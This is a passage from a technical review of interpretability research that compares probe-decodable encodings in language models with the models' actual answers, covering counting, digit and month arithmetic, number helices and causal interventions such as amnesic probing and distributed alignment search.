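The results for individual sentences are stronger because they compare a model with itself. In four difficult sets of sentences, Agarwal and colleagues checked whether the main probe found the one link that matters, such as the link between "guests" and "donate", and whether the model preferred the right sentence. In three of the sets, the two results agreed only 40 to 60 per cent of the time for most models, about as often as two coin tosses would. Of all 67 sets, only eight had at least five models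 with significantly better trees for the pairs they got right.

These results show that this kind of probe score is a poor guide to performance, but they don't show whether models use the encoded trees. Agarwal and colleagues go too far in suggesting that the results make it unnecessary to ask. If all 32 models encode the important links well enough for their own later layers, further differences in probe scores could be irrelevant even though every model uses the encoding. A model might also choose between "donate" and "donates" by tracking whether the subject is plural, which doesn't require the tree that the probe looks for.

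### Asking a model what a probe can recover

A more direct comparison is to ask a model for the very property that the probe predicts. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, did this with requests to an assistant that can use tools. Each request has three labels, which record

- whether it needs information from outside,
- whether it needs processing such as arithmetic,
- whether it changes something in the world, as a booking does.

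The researchers trained linear probes on 1,600 labelled requests, using the activations at the last token before the model starts to answer. They then gave the model the definitions and four worked examples, and asked it to label 920 new requests.

| | All three labels right, probes (%) | All three labels right, model's answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0 | 68.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.8 | 69.5 |
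| Qwen 3 8B | 92.5 | 59.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 92.5 | 54.4 |

For Llama, on 29.6 per cent of the requests the probes were fully right but the model's answer was not, and the reverse was true on 3.6 per cent.

Choo and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the words and letter sequences of the same 1,600 requests, without any language model. It got all three labels right 86.0 per cent of the time, more often than any of the four models did in their answers. The classifier beat Llama's answers by 18 points and Llama's probes beat them by 26, so most of the probes' lead can be matched without access to Llama's activations. That lead is therefore weak evidence that Llama knows the labels but can't express them. The probes and the classifier did better most likely because they learned how the labellers applied the labels from 1,600 examples, while Llama saw four.

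The results for individual labels fit this explanation. Llama's answers were almost as good as the probe's on whether a request changes something in the world (98.0 against 99.2 per cent), which usually depends on a verb such as "book". Llama did much worse than the probe on whether a request needs outside information (78.8 against 97.3 per cent). That label depends on what one expects a model to know already, so examples should help more with it.

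The activations contain information that the simple classifier missed. Choo and colleagues wrote 220 requests with misleading wording, such as a question that is about a report titled "Current Stock" and already states the number it asks for. Llama's probes got all three labels right in 60.5 per cent of these, compared with 38.6 per cent for the best classifier based on the text alone. Choo and colleagues don't report the models' own answers to these requests, which would have been a more interesting comparison, and they didn't test whether the models use the decoded information when they choose a tool.

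A model's answers can also be more accurate than the predictions of probes trained on it. In *Behavior and Representation in Open-Weight Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization*, Da Ros, Di Gaspero and Roitero (2025) studied five models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. They gave each model the data for problems such as packing items into bins or colouring a graph, asked for numbers that describe the problem, and counted an answer as correct if it was within 1 per cent of the true value. Separately, they ran the models on the data without a question and trained probes on the last layer to predict the same numbers.

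Some of these numbers appear in the text. One graph starts with a line giving its 100 nodes and 1,902 edges, and the models could report such values reliably. The average number of edges per node has to be calculated (2 × 1,902/100 = 38.04), and the models did much worse on values like this. Probes sometimes did better than direct questions on these values, but in other cases direct questions did as well or better. The abstract describes a consistent gap in favour of the hidden encoding, but the detailed results show many exceptions in both directions.

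A probe can predict 38.04 even if the activations don't contain the result of a division. If larger graphs in the collection tend to have more edges per node, graph size alone gives a fair estimate. Da Ros and colleagues acknowledge this and interpret their probes as detecting a statistical signal rather than a procedure for computing the value.

Their results also show that a model's score depends on the prompt. Asking for a few sentences of reasoning first made the 3-billion-parameter Llama worse on every kind of value. It helped the 8-billion-parameter model on values that need a calculation and the 70-billion-parameter model on all of them. The smallest model did worse partly because, on the harder values, it often reached its 512-token limit before giving a number. These missing answers counted as failures, although they are weak evidence that the model couldn't do the calculation.

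### Counting repetitions, and the argument from capacity

Khoshnoodi and Bargal (2026), in *RepProbe*, make a stronger claim about what causes the failure. They showed video-language models clips of people exercising, each with 1 to 20 complete repetitions, and asked for the number of repetitions. They also trained a linear probe on 1,000 clips for each of the two best general models, Cosmos-Reason2-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B. The probe used the activation after the last layer at the last token of the prompt, which is the same activation the readout uses to produce the first token of the answer.

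The first four rows below come from clips spread evenly over the 20 counts. The last two are simple rules whose scores follow from arithmetic.

| | Average error | Within one of the true count (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason2, answer | 3.91 | 37.9 |
| Cosmos-Reason2, probe | 2.49 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3-VL, answer | 7.88 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3-VL, probe | 3.05 | 44.7 |
| Always answering 10 | 5.00 | 15 |
| Answering 4, 10 or 17 for a low, medium or high count | 1.65 | 45 |

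The probes are clearly more accurate than the models' answers, and Qwen3-VL's average error is worse than that of always answering 10. But someone who could tell only whether a count was low (1 to 6), medium (7 to 13) or high (14 to 20) would have a smaller average error than either probe. So on real videos, the probes recover only a rough sense of how many repetitions there were. When Khoshnoodi and Bargal shuffled the labels, the probe for Cosmos-Reason2 had an average error of 6.57, about what random guessing gives. This shows that the probe depends on a real relationship between activations and counts, but the activations might reflect something correlated with the number of repetitions rather than the repetitions themselves.

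Clips with more repetitions tend to be longer, so the probe could be predicting the count from clip length. For Cosmos-Reason2, length alone predicted the count much less accurately than the probe did. After the researchers controlled for length, the probe's predictions still correlated with the true count at 0.71, compared with 0.33 for the model's answers.

They also made artificial clips in which, for example, a disc flashes a certain number of times in four seconds. The probes were within one of the true count more than 90 per cent of the time, while neither model was ever within one for 7 or more repetitions. Every clip has the same length, so length gives no clue to the count, but the flash rate gives the same information as the count. The models received about 16 frames per clip, which is less than one frame per flash when there are 20 flashes. The probes more likely distinguish the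 patterns of frames that different rates produce, since a model could hardly have kept a running tally of the flashes from so few frames.

Results from earlier layers also suggest that the models do little counting. The probe's average error for Cosmos-Reason2 was 2.91 after the first layer and 2.49 after the last. For Qwen3-VL, it fell from 4.09 to 3.05. Much of the information the final probe uses is therefore available almost as soon as the model has combined the frames.

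Khoshnoodi and Bargal nevertheless place the failure in the "output pathway". The readout and the probe are both linear maps applied to the final activation after a rescaling step. They argue that the probe has no more capacity than the readout, so any count the probe finds is also available to the readout. On this view, a model that still answers wrongly has represented the count but failed to output it.

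The premise about capacity is right, but it doesn't support this conclusion. The researchers choose the probe's weights to answer one question. The readout's weights are fixed, and the model uses the same ones for every next token in every text. Leaving out the rescaling, the readout gives answer c the score

score(c) = u_c · h,

where h is the final activation and u_c is the row of the readout matrix for c. Which of two answers wins depends only on (u_c − u_c′) · h. For 20 possible answers, all these differences together span at most 19 directions, while h has thousands of dimensions. A count encoded at right angles to those 19 directions has no effect on which answer wins, yet a probe can still pick it up.

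Suppose h has two coordinates and the model must choose between "three" and "fifteen". The first coordinate is 1 after three repetitions and −1 after fifteen. The second is always 1. If the readout's row for "three" is (0, 1) and its row for "fifteen" is (0, 2), the scores are 1 and 2 whatever the video shows, so the model always answers "fifteen". A probe that reads the first coordinate is always right. Changing the two rows could fix the answers, but it would also change how the model scores "three" and "fifteen" in every other text. Otherwise, the model would have to learn a computation in an earlier layer that moves the count into the direction the readout uses.

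So the gap could come from a missing step anywhere between the layer where the count is first detectable and the last layer. It is fair to call this an output failure only if the output pathway includes all the layers that should have turned the encoding into an answer. The model may also never have encoded an exact count, at least for real videos, since the probes' own errors are large. The linear probe may even have done part of the computation itself, by adding up by-products as described for weekday sums.

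Khoshnoodi and Bargal only partly explain which wrong numbers the models output. Among the number words from "one" to "twenty", Qwen3-VL mostly gave the highest score to "fifteen" and Cosmos-Reason2 to "eighteen". They relate this kind of bias to how common each number is in ordinary text, but the correlation between that frequency and the models' freely written answers is 0.41, which falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance with only 20 numbers. They leave the mechanism to future work.

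### Digits that can be decoded, and mistakes in digits

In arithmetic with ordinary numbers, a model's mistakes resemble the way it encodes the numbers. Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, asked Llama 3 8B to add seven numbers whose sum was below 1,000. Most of the wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. For sums of four to eight numbers, about 80 per cent of the errors affected a single digit. If the correct sum was 833, the model was more likely to answer 823 or 633 than 834.

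Llama has a single token for every number up to 999, so these mistakes don't come from writing the answer one digit at a time. The model was also no more accurate when two numbers were further apart. It picked the larger number 94 per cent of the time when the two differed only in the last digit and 92 per cent of the time when they differed only in the first.

Levy and Geva suspected that the model represents each digit of a number separately. To test this, they trained a circular probe for each digit, with b positions on the circle for base b, similar to the probes Engels and colleagues had used for weekdays. They fitted the probes to 1,800 numbers and tested them on 200 others, in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The scores are the share of numbers for which the probes got every digit right, averaged over all but the earliest layers.

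| Base | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 9 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 11 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 2,000 (the whole number at once) | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Bases 9 and 11 are a good control because their probes are almost the same in form and difficulty as those for base 10, so the big difference in accuracy must come from the activations. The whole-number probe's zero accuracy is less informative, because a circle with 2,000 positions leaves only 0.18 degrees between neighbours, and the probe would need extremely high precision to tell them apart. The models may still encode a number's rough size, and Levy and Geva don't rule out additional encodings.

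They also tested whether Llama uses the digit circles. In prompts such as "375 + 0 =", they moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle in layer 3, which should turn 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended number only 10 to 15 per cent of the time, depending on the digit, though about half of the results came close. A random number would be correct 0.1 per cent of the time. So the circles affect the answer, but either other encodings also matter or some of the information had already moved elsewhere.

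Llama gets about half of its sums right when it adds seven two-digit numbers, far below the probes' 91 per cent for reading a single number. This gap is expected, because one misread digit is enough to make a sum wrong. But an error in the addition could look the same, since a missed carry also gives an answer that is off by exactly 10 or 100, even if the model has read every digit correctly. The pattern of mistakes supports the idea that the model works digit by digit, but it doesn't show whether the model goes wrong in reading the digits or in combining them.

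### What size does to the encoding

The comparisons of probes with direct answers mostly involve models of 7 billion parameters or more. Smaller models may both encode concepts less well and lack the later steps needed to use them. Holmes, a benchmark published in 2024, used probes to compare more than 50 language models on a wide range of linguistic properties. These properties were generally easier to decode from larger models, although the type of model and instruction tuning also mattered.

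Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, studied how emotional states are arranged in a model's activations rather than whether they can be decoded. He used base and instruction-trained versions of six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For each of the 12 versions, he averaged the activations over short passages about each of 21 emotional states, such as fear or pride. He then subtracted the overall average and measured how close the states were to one another.

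The arrangement was much the same in five of the six model families. Correlations between the instruction-trained versions ranged from 0.74 to 0.92, and all were above 0.8 among the three families with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The encoding in a model with 1.5 billion parameters can therefore be arranged in nearly the same orderly way as in one with 8 billion.

Gemma-3 1B, the smallest model, was the exception. The arrangement in its base version correlated at only about 0.2 with the arrangement in every other model, including its own instruction-trained version. Jeong relates this to anisotropy, which he measures as the average cosine similarity between the activations for 20 unrelated sentences, such as "Today is Tuesday." A value near 1 means the activations all point in almost the same direction.

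| | Anisotropy |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3 1B, base | 0.997 |
| Gemma-3 1B, instruction-trained | 0.982 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.848 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.627 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.680 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.491 |

Highly anisotropic vectors can still carry information. The vectors (10, 0.5) and (10, −0.5) have a cosine similarity of 0.995, but the sign of the second coordinate tells them apart. Subtracting the average, as Jeong does for the emotions, removes the large shared part, but the remaining differences may be tiny compared with the rounding errors in the original numbers.

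Rounding is a real concern for the base version of Gemma-3 1B. Jeong ran all the models with 16-bit numbers, and this one stopped producing valid values from about the twelfth of its 26 layers. Its reported results come from layer 9, before this happened, but he can't rule out that limited precision contributed to them. Running the model again with more precise numbers would show whether it did.

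Instruction training raised Gemma's correlation with the five other families to between 0.53 and 0.63, but hardly changed the arrangement in those families. Jeong suggests that such training reorganises only encodings that were poorly organised before it, and presents this as a hypothesis because it rests on one model.

Across all 12 models, anisotropy fell as the number of parameters rose, with a rank correlation of −0.82. The models are six pairs of close relatives, from families with different training data, so the effective sample is smaller than 12. A second measure, the spread of the distances between emotions, is hard to interpret because the poorly organised Gemma model has the largest spread, whereas Jeong treats a large spread as a sign that a model separates emotions well.

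In a comparison by Da Ros and colleagues, model size affected the models' answers more than the usefulness of their encodings. Larger models gave better answers when asked for values that need a calculation. But when a classifier used the models' activations to predict which algorithm would solve a problem best, there was no significant difference between activations from the 3-billion-parameter model and those from the 120-billion-parameter model. A small advantage for larger models could easily have gone unnoticed, because the best type of classifier was only about 4 percentage points more accurate than always choosing the algorithm that won most often.

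Size alone doesn't determine whether an encoding is clean, since GPT-2 has about an eighth of Gemma-3 1B's parameters and still encodes the weekdays in an ordered circle. Nobody seems to have measured the weekday circle in Gemma-3 1B or the emotions in GPT-2, so it is unclear whether the difference comes from the models or the concepts.

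## Interventions that test whether an encoding is used

Removing an encoding from a model's activations should make the model's output worse if the model relies on that encoding, and should make no difference otherwise. This test works only if the intervention leaves everything else in the activations unchanged, and much of the research on interventions has tried to get closer to that.

### Removing an encoding

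In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) studied BERT, a model with about 110 million parameters that predicts words from the text on both sides of them. They removed one grammatical property from the activation just before word prediction and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word.

To remove a property, they trained a linear probe for it and deleted the directions the probe used. If the rows of W are those directions, the remaining activation is

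(I − W⁺W)h,

where W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W. The probe gets nothing from what is left. A new probe might still find the property in other directions, so they repeated the procedure until no linear probe did noticeably better than always giving the most common label.

Deleting many directions can hurt a model whatever they contain, so the researchers deleted the same number of random directions as a control. BERT's accuracy before any removal was about 94 per cent.

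| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (%) | Always giving the most common label (%) | Word accuracy without the property (%) | Word accuracy without random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 264 | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
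| Part of speech (45 classes) | 585 | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

The probe finds phrase boundaries easily, but removing information about them did not reduce BERT's accuracy at predicting words when the input included the word to be predicted. When the researchers masked that word, as in BERT's training, removing the same information lowered accuracy by about one point, slightly more than removing random directions did. BERT therefore makes little use of phrase boundaries at this stage, though it may have used them in earlier layers.

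The row for grammatical relations shows the method's main weakness. Removing this property also destroyed other information, probably because properties of words correlate with one another and share directions. The removal left only 30 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and removing 738 random directions did nearly as much damage. Elazar and colleagues also gave the removed labels back to the model and retrained the last step to use them. Accuracy recovered fully for the 12 parts of speech but only to 74 per cent for grammatical relations.

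### Swapping one value for another

A swap does less damage than a removal because it replaces one realistic value with another, but the researcher must know which part of the activation to swap. Engels and colleagues used a plane they had found with a probe. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, selects the part to swap by its effect on the model's answers.

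To find where a model stores the starting month when it answers "What month is two months after April?", we take a second prompt, "What month is six months after October?", and guess that some small subspace of the activation holds the starting month. If the guess is right, swapping in that part of the activation from the second prompt should make the model answer the first with "December", which is two months after October. The swap has the same form as the one for the weekday plane, h + P(h′ − h). Here P = RRᵀ, and the orthonormal columns of R span the subspace. We keep the model's weights frozen and adjust R by gradient descent until swaps on many pairs of prompts produce the predicted answers. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of new pairs on which the swap produces the predicted answer.

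Distributed alignment search looks for any subspace that affects the answer, so it can find one that the model doesn't normally use. For example, suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for October and −1 for April, but no later layer reads it. Later layers read the second, but it is 0 for every ordinary prompt. If the search picks the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2, swapping October into an April prompt changes the activation from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). Later layers now read a nonzero value, so the answer can change, even though the model normally uses neither coordinate to compute with months. Makelov and colleagues described this problem in 2024. Results from distributed alignment search are therefore more convincing when other experiments confirm them.

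### Adding months in base 10

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues used the method in *Arithmetic in the Wild* to find out how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about months, weekdays and hours. The model represents the months on a circle at the token "August". To answer "What month is six months after August?", it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, instead of turning halfway around that circle.

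The researchers first looked for the layer that combines the inputs. At the last token of the prompt, they searched for one subspace that holds the starting point, one that holds the number to add, and one that holds the answer. The table gives the interchange intervention accuracies around the MLP in layer 18.

| | Starting point, before the MLP (%) | Number to add, before the MLP (%) | Answer, after the MLP (%) |
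|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4 | 97.5 | 85.2 |
| Weekdays | 98.7 | 98.5 | 98.3 |
| Hours | 94.0 | 95.6 | 94.3 |
| Ordinary addition | 61.7 | 63.8 | 96.6 |

The accuracy for the starting month falls by about 80 points after the MLP, so by then the model has combined the month with the number. Ordinary sums such as "6+8=" show the same change at the same layer, which suggested a shared mechanism.

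In one intervention, researchers swapped activations between cyclic tasks, such as month arithmetic, and ordinary addition. They merged the answer subspaces for months and ordinary addition, then copied that part of the activation for "6+8=" into prompts about months. The sum is 14, which wraps around to the second month, so the model should answer "February" whatever the month prompt asked. At layer 18, this worked about as often as the model correctly answers comparable month questions without the intervention. For all three cyclic tasks, it worked at least 40 per cent of the time.

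In the reverse swap, copying from "six months after August" into an ordinary addition made the model answer 14. Such swaps gave the predicted sum more than 60 per cent of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. They never made a month more likely as the answer. Month prompts with sums of 3 and 15 gave different numbers, although both should lead to March. So at layer 18 the model has added the numbers but hasn't yet wrapped the result around at 12.

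Feucht and colleagues also looked for a circle of answers with the kind of circular probe Engels and colleagues had used. They found the circle of starting months at the month's own token in all layers, but couldn't reliably find a circle of answers at the last token until layers 22 to 25. This is weaker evidence than the swaps, because the probe covered only the five largest principal components. In Mistral 7B, the circle of answers also hadn't shown up in a plain plot of principal components.

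These findings are compatible with the earlier interventions in which moving a day along its circle changed the answer. The model can read the month or day named in the prompt from its position on the circle, and later layers can convert that into a number. So a model can use a circular encoding as an input without using the circular shape to do the addition.

### Twenty-eight neurons for several tasks

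Llama represents the sum itself on circles whose periods suit decimal numbers rather than months. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on ordinary additions and found circles with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For example, 14 lies at position 0 on the circle with period 2 and at position 4 on those with periods 5 and 10. As in Nanda and colleagues' network, having several circles helps separate neighbouring numbers.

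They then used these probes to change the model's answers about months. The sum for "four months after March" is 7, so moving the positions on the circles to those for 6 should change the answer from July to June. Interventions like this did shift the probabilities to the intended months, but the researchers had to make the circles ten times their natural size. Goodfire, the company where much of the work took place, acknowledges in its own account, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, that this leaves the explanation incomplete.

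Switching off neurons provides evidence that doesn't depend on such strong steering. Only 28 neurons in the MLP of layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of the total, write mainly into the answer subspace for addition. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the other neurons in that MLP lowered it only to 86 per cent. The same selection rule gave 16 neurons for months and 15 for weekdays, all among the 28.

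Llama's MLPs are well suited to combining two inputs. With g and u as two sets of weights, each neuron computes

SiLU(g · h) × (u · h),

where SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. On questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons take one factor from the starting point and the other from the number to add. One neuron's first factor, for instance, responds to hours that are multiples of five, and its second to numbers that are one more than a multiple of five. The product supplies the interaction that modular addition requires. For each period, the outputs of several neurons add up to a vector that points to the right position on the circle.

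The evidence is less consistent for weekdays. The swaps between weekdays and ordinary addition made sense only if Monday counts as 5, but the steering worked best with Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues say they don't know how Llama numbers the weekdays. They did find that the shared neurons affect its weekday answers, so it probably uses some of the same mechanism, but the claim that it simply adds in base 10 is better supported for months.

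### A correct sum and a wrong month

Llama's errors also suggest that it doesn't answer by moving around a circle. The questions asked it to add up to two full cycles, and it did much worse when the sum exceeded the length of one cycle. On a circle, moving four months on from November is no harder than moving four months on from January.

| Sum before wrapping around | Months (% correct) | Weekdays (% correct) | Hours (% correct) |
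|---|---|---|---|
| Up to one cycle | 100 | 95.2 | 100 |
| Between one and two cycles | 68.1 | 87.8 | 81.1 |
| Between two and three cycles | 30.8 | 25.0 | 17.8 |

Feucht and colleagues then checked whether the addition itself had gone wrong. They took month prompts that the model answered incorrectly, such as "twenty months after October", and copied the layer-18 encoding of the sum into ordinary addition prompts. In 63 per cent of these interventions, the model gave the correct sum, which is 30 in this example. In those cases, it had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into the right month, such as 30 into June.

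The true share of correct sums may be higher, because the swap doesn't always work. Its success rate for month prompts in general was also just over 60 per cent. If faulty additions caused most of the wrong answers, the rate for wrongly answered prompts should be clearly lower. It is more likely that Llama usually completes the addition and goes wrong when it wraps the sum around or converts it to a month. It was also poor at explicit questions such as "What is (6 + 8) mod 12?", so it doesn't seem to have a general way of calculating remainders. The researchers didn't investigate how it converts sums to months.

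This is the most direct evidence so far that a model can represent a correct intermediate result and still fail the task. It also shows that a wrong final answer tells us little about where the computation failed. No one has made the corresponding measurement on GPT-2, so its near-chance score on weekdays could mean that it doesn't do the addition or that it fails at some other step.

For additions of at most one full cycle, Llama-3.1-8B answered 118 of 144 month questions (82 per cent) and 45 of 49 weekday questions (92 per cent) correctly. In Engels and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3 8B answered 143 of the month questions and 29 of the weekday questions correctly. The sums were the same, but the models were different releases, and one set of prompts asked a question while the other left a sentence to complete. We can't tell which difference mattered. Llama 3 8B's near-perfect month score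 includes almost all the questions that wrap around, so trouble with wrapping is not inherent to models with 8 billion parameters.

### A number helix in GPT-J

The decimal circles also play a part in ordinary addition in other models. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and gets 80.5 per cent of them right. They modelled the activation for a number a as a weighted combination of nine functions, namely a itself and

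cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T)

for periods T of 2, 5, 10 and 100. With a single period, these functions trace a helix, because the number moves steadily along a line while going round a circle.

One experiment tested whether GPT-J uses a helical encoding of numbers by replacing a number's activation with the helix's approximation of it and measuring how much this raised the score of the right answer. It compared the helix with the nine largest principal components and with a nine-term polynomial. The reported effects are the largest in any layer.

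| Task | Whole activation | Helix | Nine principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solving x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition and subtraction, the helix preserves most of the information GPT-J needs. Removing the helix from the activation hurts addition about as much as removing the whole activation. For multiplication and division, the principal components do better than the helix, so GPT-J must also use something the helix misses. The smooth polynomial does as well as the helix for division, which suggests that the periodic part adds little there. So the same encoding of a number can matter more for one calculation than for another.

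Further patching experiments traced addition through the model. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, carry the two helices to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into scores for the possible answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark believe that the model multiplies sines and cosines as in the Clock method, but they could not isolate that calculation. Their results show that GPT-J uses circular number encodings for addition, but they don't establish how it combines them.

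### Comparing numbers along a line

For some tasks, a model doesn't need the curved part of an encoding. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct pairs of two-digit numbers and asked for the larger. The model's number activations lie along a curve, but the researchers could change its choice by moving them along a single straight direction.

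An attention head in layer 14 copies the first number to the position of the second, where the model represents the pair as

x = v₁f₁(y₁) + v₂f₂(y₂).

Here y₁ and y₂ are the numbers, v₁ and v₂ are nearly perpendicular directions, and f₁ and f₂ grow roughly with the size of each number. Six neurons in layer 14 mostly respond to limited ranges of the numbers, and six in layer 15 combine their outputs to compute which number is larger. When the researchers prevented these 12 neurons from reacting to a patch, the patch had much less effect on the answer.

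Hindupur and colleagues patched activations from a prompt with the numbers 60 and 10 into one with 3 and 10. The model answered 3, not 60. The patch had carried over the information that the first number was larger, and the model then looked up the first number in its current prompt.

It makes sense that a line is enough here. If the first answer gets the score y₁ and the second gets y₂, the larger number always has the higher score. The task therefore has an additive solution, unlike addition around a cycle. Hindupur and colleagues limit their claim to ordered concepts that don't wrap around. Their patches show that these directions are sufficient to change the answer, but not that they are necessary.

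### High probe scores with different effects

Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, compared how Gemma-2-2B (2.6 billion parameters), Gemma-2-9B (9.2 billion) and Qwen3-4B (4.0 billion) handle ordered quantities such as the indentation level of Python code. For every attention head, they measured how much the head's query matrix changes the distances between the average activations for different levels. Their twist score is one minus the correlation between the distances before and after applying the matrix.

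| | Probe accuracy for indentation (%) | Highest twist score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 94.3 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.7 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-4B | 94.4 | 0.80 |

Qwen's heads rearrange the levels much more, but the almost identical probe scores don't show this difference. A high twist score doesn't always mean that a head rearranges the levels in an orderly way. Qwen's most strongly twisting heads for indentation kept the levels largely in order, but those for number size mostly scrambled them.

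Probes became much less accurate when Bassi and Tomar replaced the three main directions of an encoding, while replacing three random directions usually made almost no difference. They measured the probes' accuracy rather than the model's output, so this intervention tests where the information is but not whether the model uses it. Their result shows that the models process the encoding differently, but not that they differ in how well they do any task.

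In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied 25 models, from BERT Base to Qwen2.5-7B, and found that probes could read inflectional features, such as the grammatical form of a word, in every layer. Steering these features was less effective in the middle layers of some models, where activations are compressed into far fewer dimensions, even though probe accuracy stayed high. The models may still use these features in those layers, since the steering method may work less well on compressed activations. But the result shows that a high probe score doesn't guarantee that a researcher can control the output through what the probe found.

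Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, tested several claims about an encoding on the same activations. They studied addition and multiplication in GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B, and asked of each concept in a calculation

- whether the activations distinguish its values,
- whether they form a recognisable shape,
- whether the shape belongs to the concept itself,
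- whether changing the shape's directions changes the answer.

The concepts in a calculation depend on one another, so it can be unclear which concept a shape in the activations belongs to. In 23 × 17 = 391, for example, the last digit of the answer follows from 3 × 7 = 21. If the activations represent 21, a probe can find the final 1 even if the model has no separate encoding of it. To test for this, the researchers removed related concepts and checked whether the evidence for the shape became stronger or weaker.

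Only 46 of 1,330 cases met all four criteria. Each case is one combination of model, task, layer, concept and way of preparing the activations, so many cases overlap. The small number also reflects strict thresholds and doesn't measure the share of encodings that models use. In 81 per cent of the cases, the shape came from a related concept, but these shapes affected the answer about as often as the others (42 per cent against 41 per cent). A model can evidently use an encoding that a researcher has labelled with the wrong concept.

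Removing the directions a probe had found lowered accuracy by 12.6 percentage points on average. Removing only those the shape occupies lowered it by 7.7 points. The shape's directions account for much of the drop, but the probe's subspace also contains other information that affects accuracy.

### Does the geometry do the work?

One interpretation of these results is that a model computes using the geometry of its encodings. Goodfire takes this view of Llama's addition, where neurons read positions on several circles and write the sum onto circles with the same periods. The GPT-J results also suggest this. If so, knowing the shape of an encoding should help researchers find the calculation, and Goodfire says that the earlier discovery of number circles did help with Llama.

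On the other reading, much of the geometry reflects patterns in the data. Word statistics can arrange months in a circle without any calculation, and a model may use only a simple part of that structure. Hindupur and colleagues interpret Qwen's curved number encoding this way. They claim only that describing curved structure in detail may not reveal how a model performs a given task, not that such structure is useless in general.

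The results from Llama support both readings because the model has more than one kind of circle. The decimal circles help it add, while the twelve-month circle seems only to identify the starting month and to reappear once the model has an answer. Researchers therefore have to establish the geometry's role separately for each encoding and task. A neat circle of weekdays is a reason to test whether a model adds by rotation, but it is poor evidence that the model does so, and the best-studied model seems to add months in another way.

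### The missing tests on small models

Few of these experiments test a small model on a task it fails. The detailed studies of arithmetic and comparison used models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. Elazar and colleagues studied a much smaller model, but on word prediction, which it does well. Bassi and Tomar included Gemma-2-2B but didn't test its answers. Li and Subramani also included smaller models, but these had to encode word forms rather than calculate with them.

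The studies of arithmetic also rely heavily on problems that the model answers correctly. Kantamneni and Tegmark used only prompts that the model could complete, Kumar and colleagues analysed only correctly solved problems, and Feucht and colleagues trained their search on correct answers. The exception is their test of month prompts that the model answered wrongly, but that model can answer most of the easier questions.

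Distributed alignment search learns from swaps that change one correct answer into another, so it has little to learn from when a model answers at chance. Even on a task GPT-2 can do, it has proved hard to show that the model uses a particular encoding. Hindupur and colleagues quote Hanna, Liu and Variengien, who studied how GPT-2 compares years, as saying that its ordered number encoding may be relevant but that their experiments struggled to show this causally. Their result on the U-shaped curve is therefore inconclusive, and it isn't evidence that GPT-2 ignores the curve.

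GPT-2 can name the day after a given one, so researchers could use that simpler task to test where its weekday addition fails. They could copy parts of its activations from an addition prompt into the simpler prompt and check whether the resulting day depends on both the starting day and the number. If it did, GPT-2 would have combined the two and failed only later. If it depended only on the starting day, that would suggest the addition never took place, although the sum might also be in a form that GPT-2 can't use in the simpler task.

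## Experiments that teach a model a new structure or a new task

GPT-2 learned its weekday circle and everything it can do with weekdays from the same web text, so it is hard to tell what it lacks when it fails to add days. Researchers have more control when they teach a model something new. They can present a new structure in the prompt, without changing any weights, and check whether the model can use the structure once its activations reflect it. Or they can train a model on a task it fails and measure how much training it needs.

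### A grid of words learned from the prompt

*ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) places 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", on a 4-by-4 grid. The model's prompt contains only a random walk on the grid, which is a long list of words where each word is a horizontal or vertical neighbour of the one before. The model continues the list correctly if it names any neighbour of the last word.

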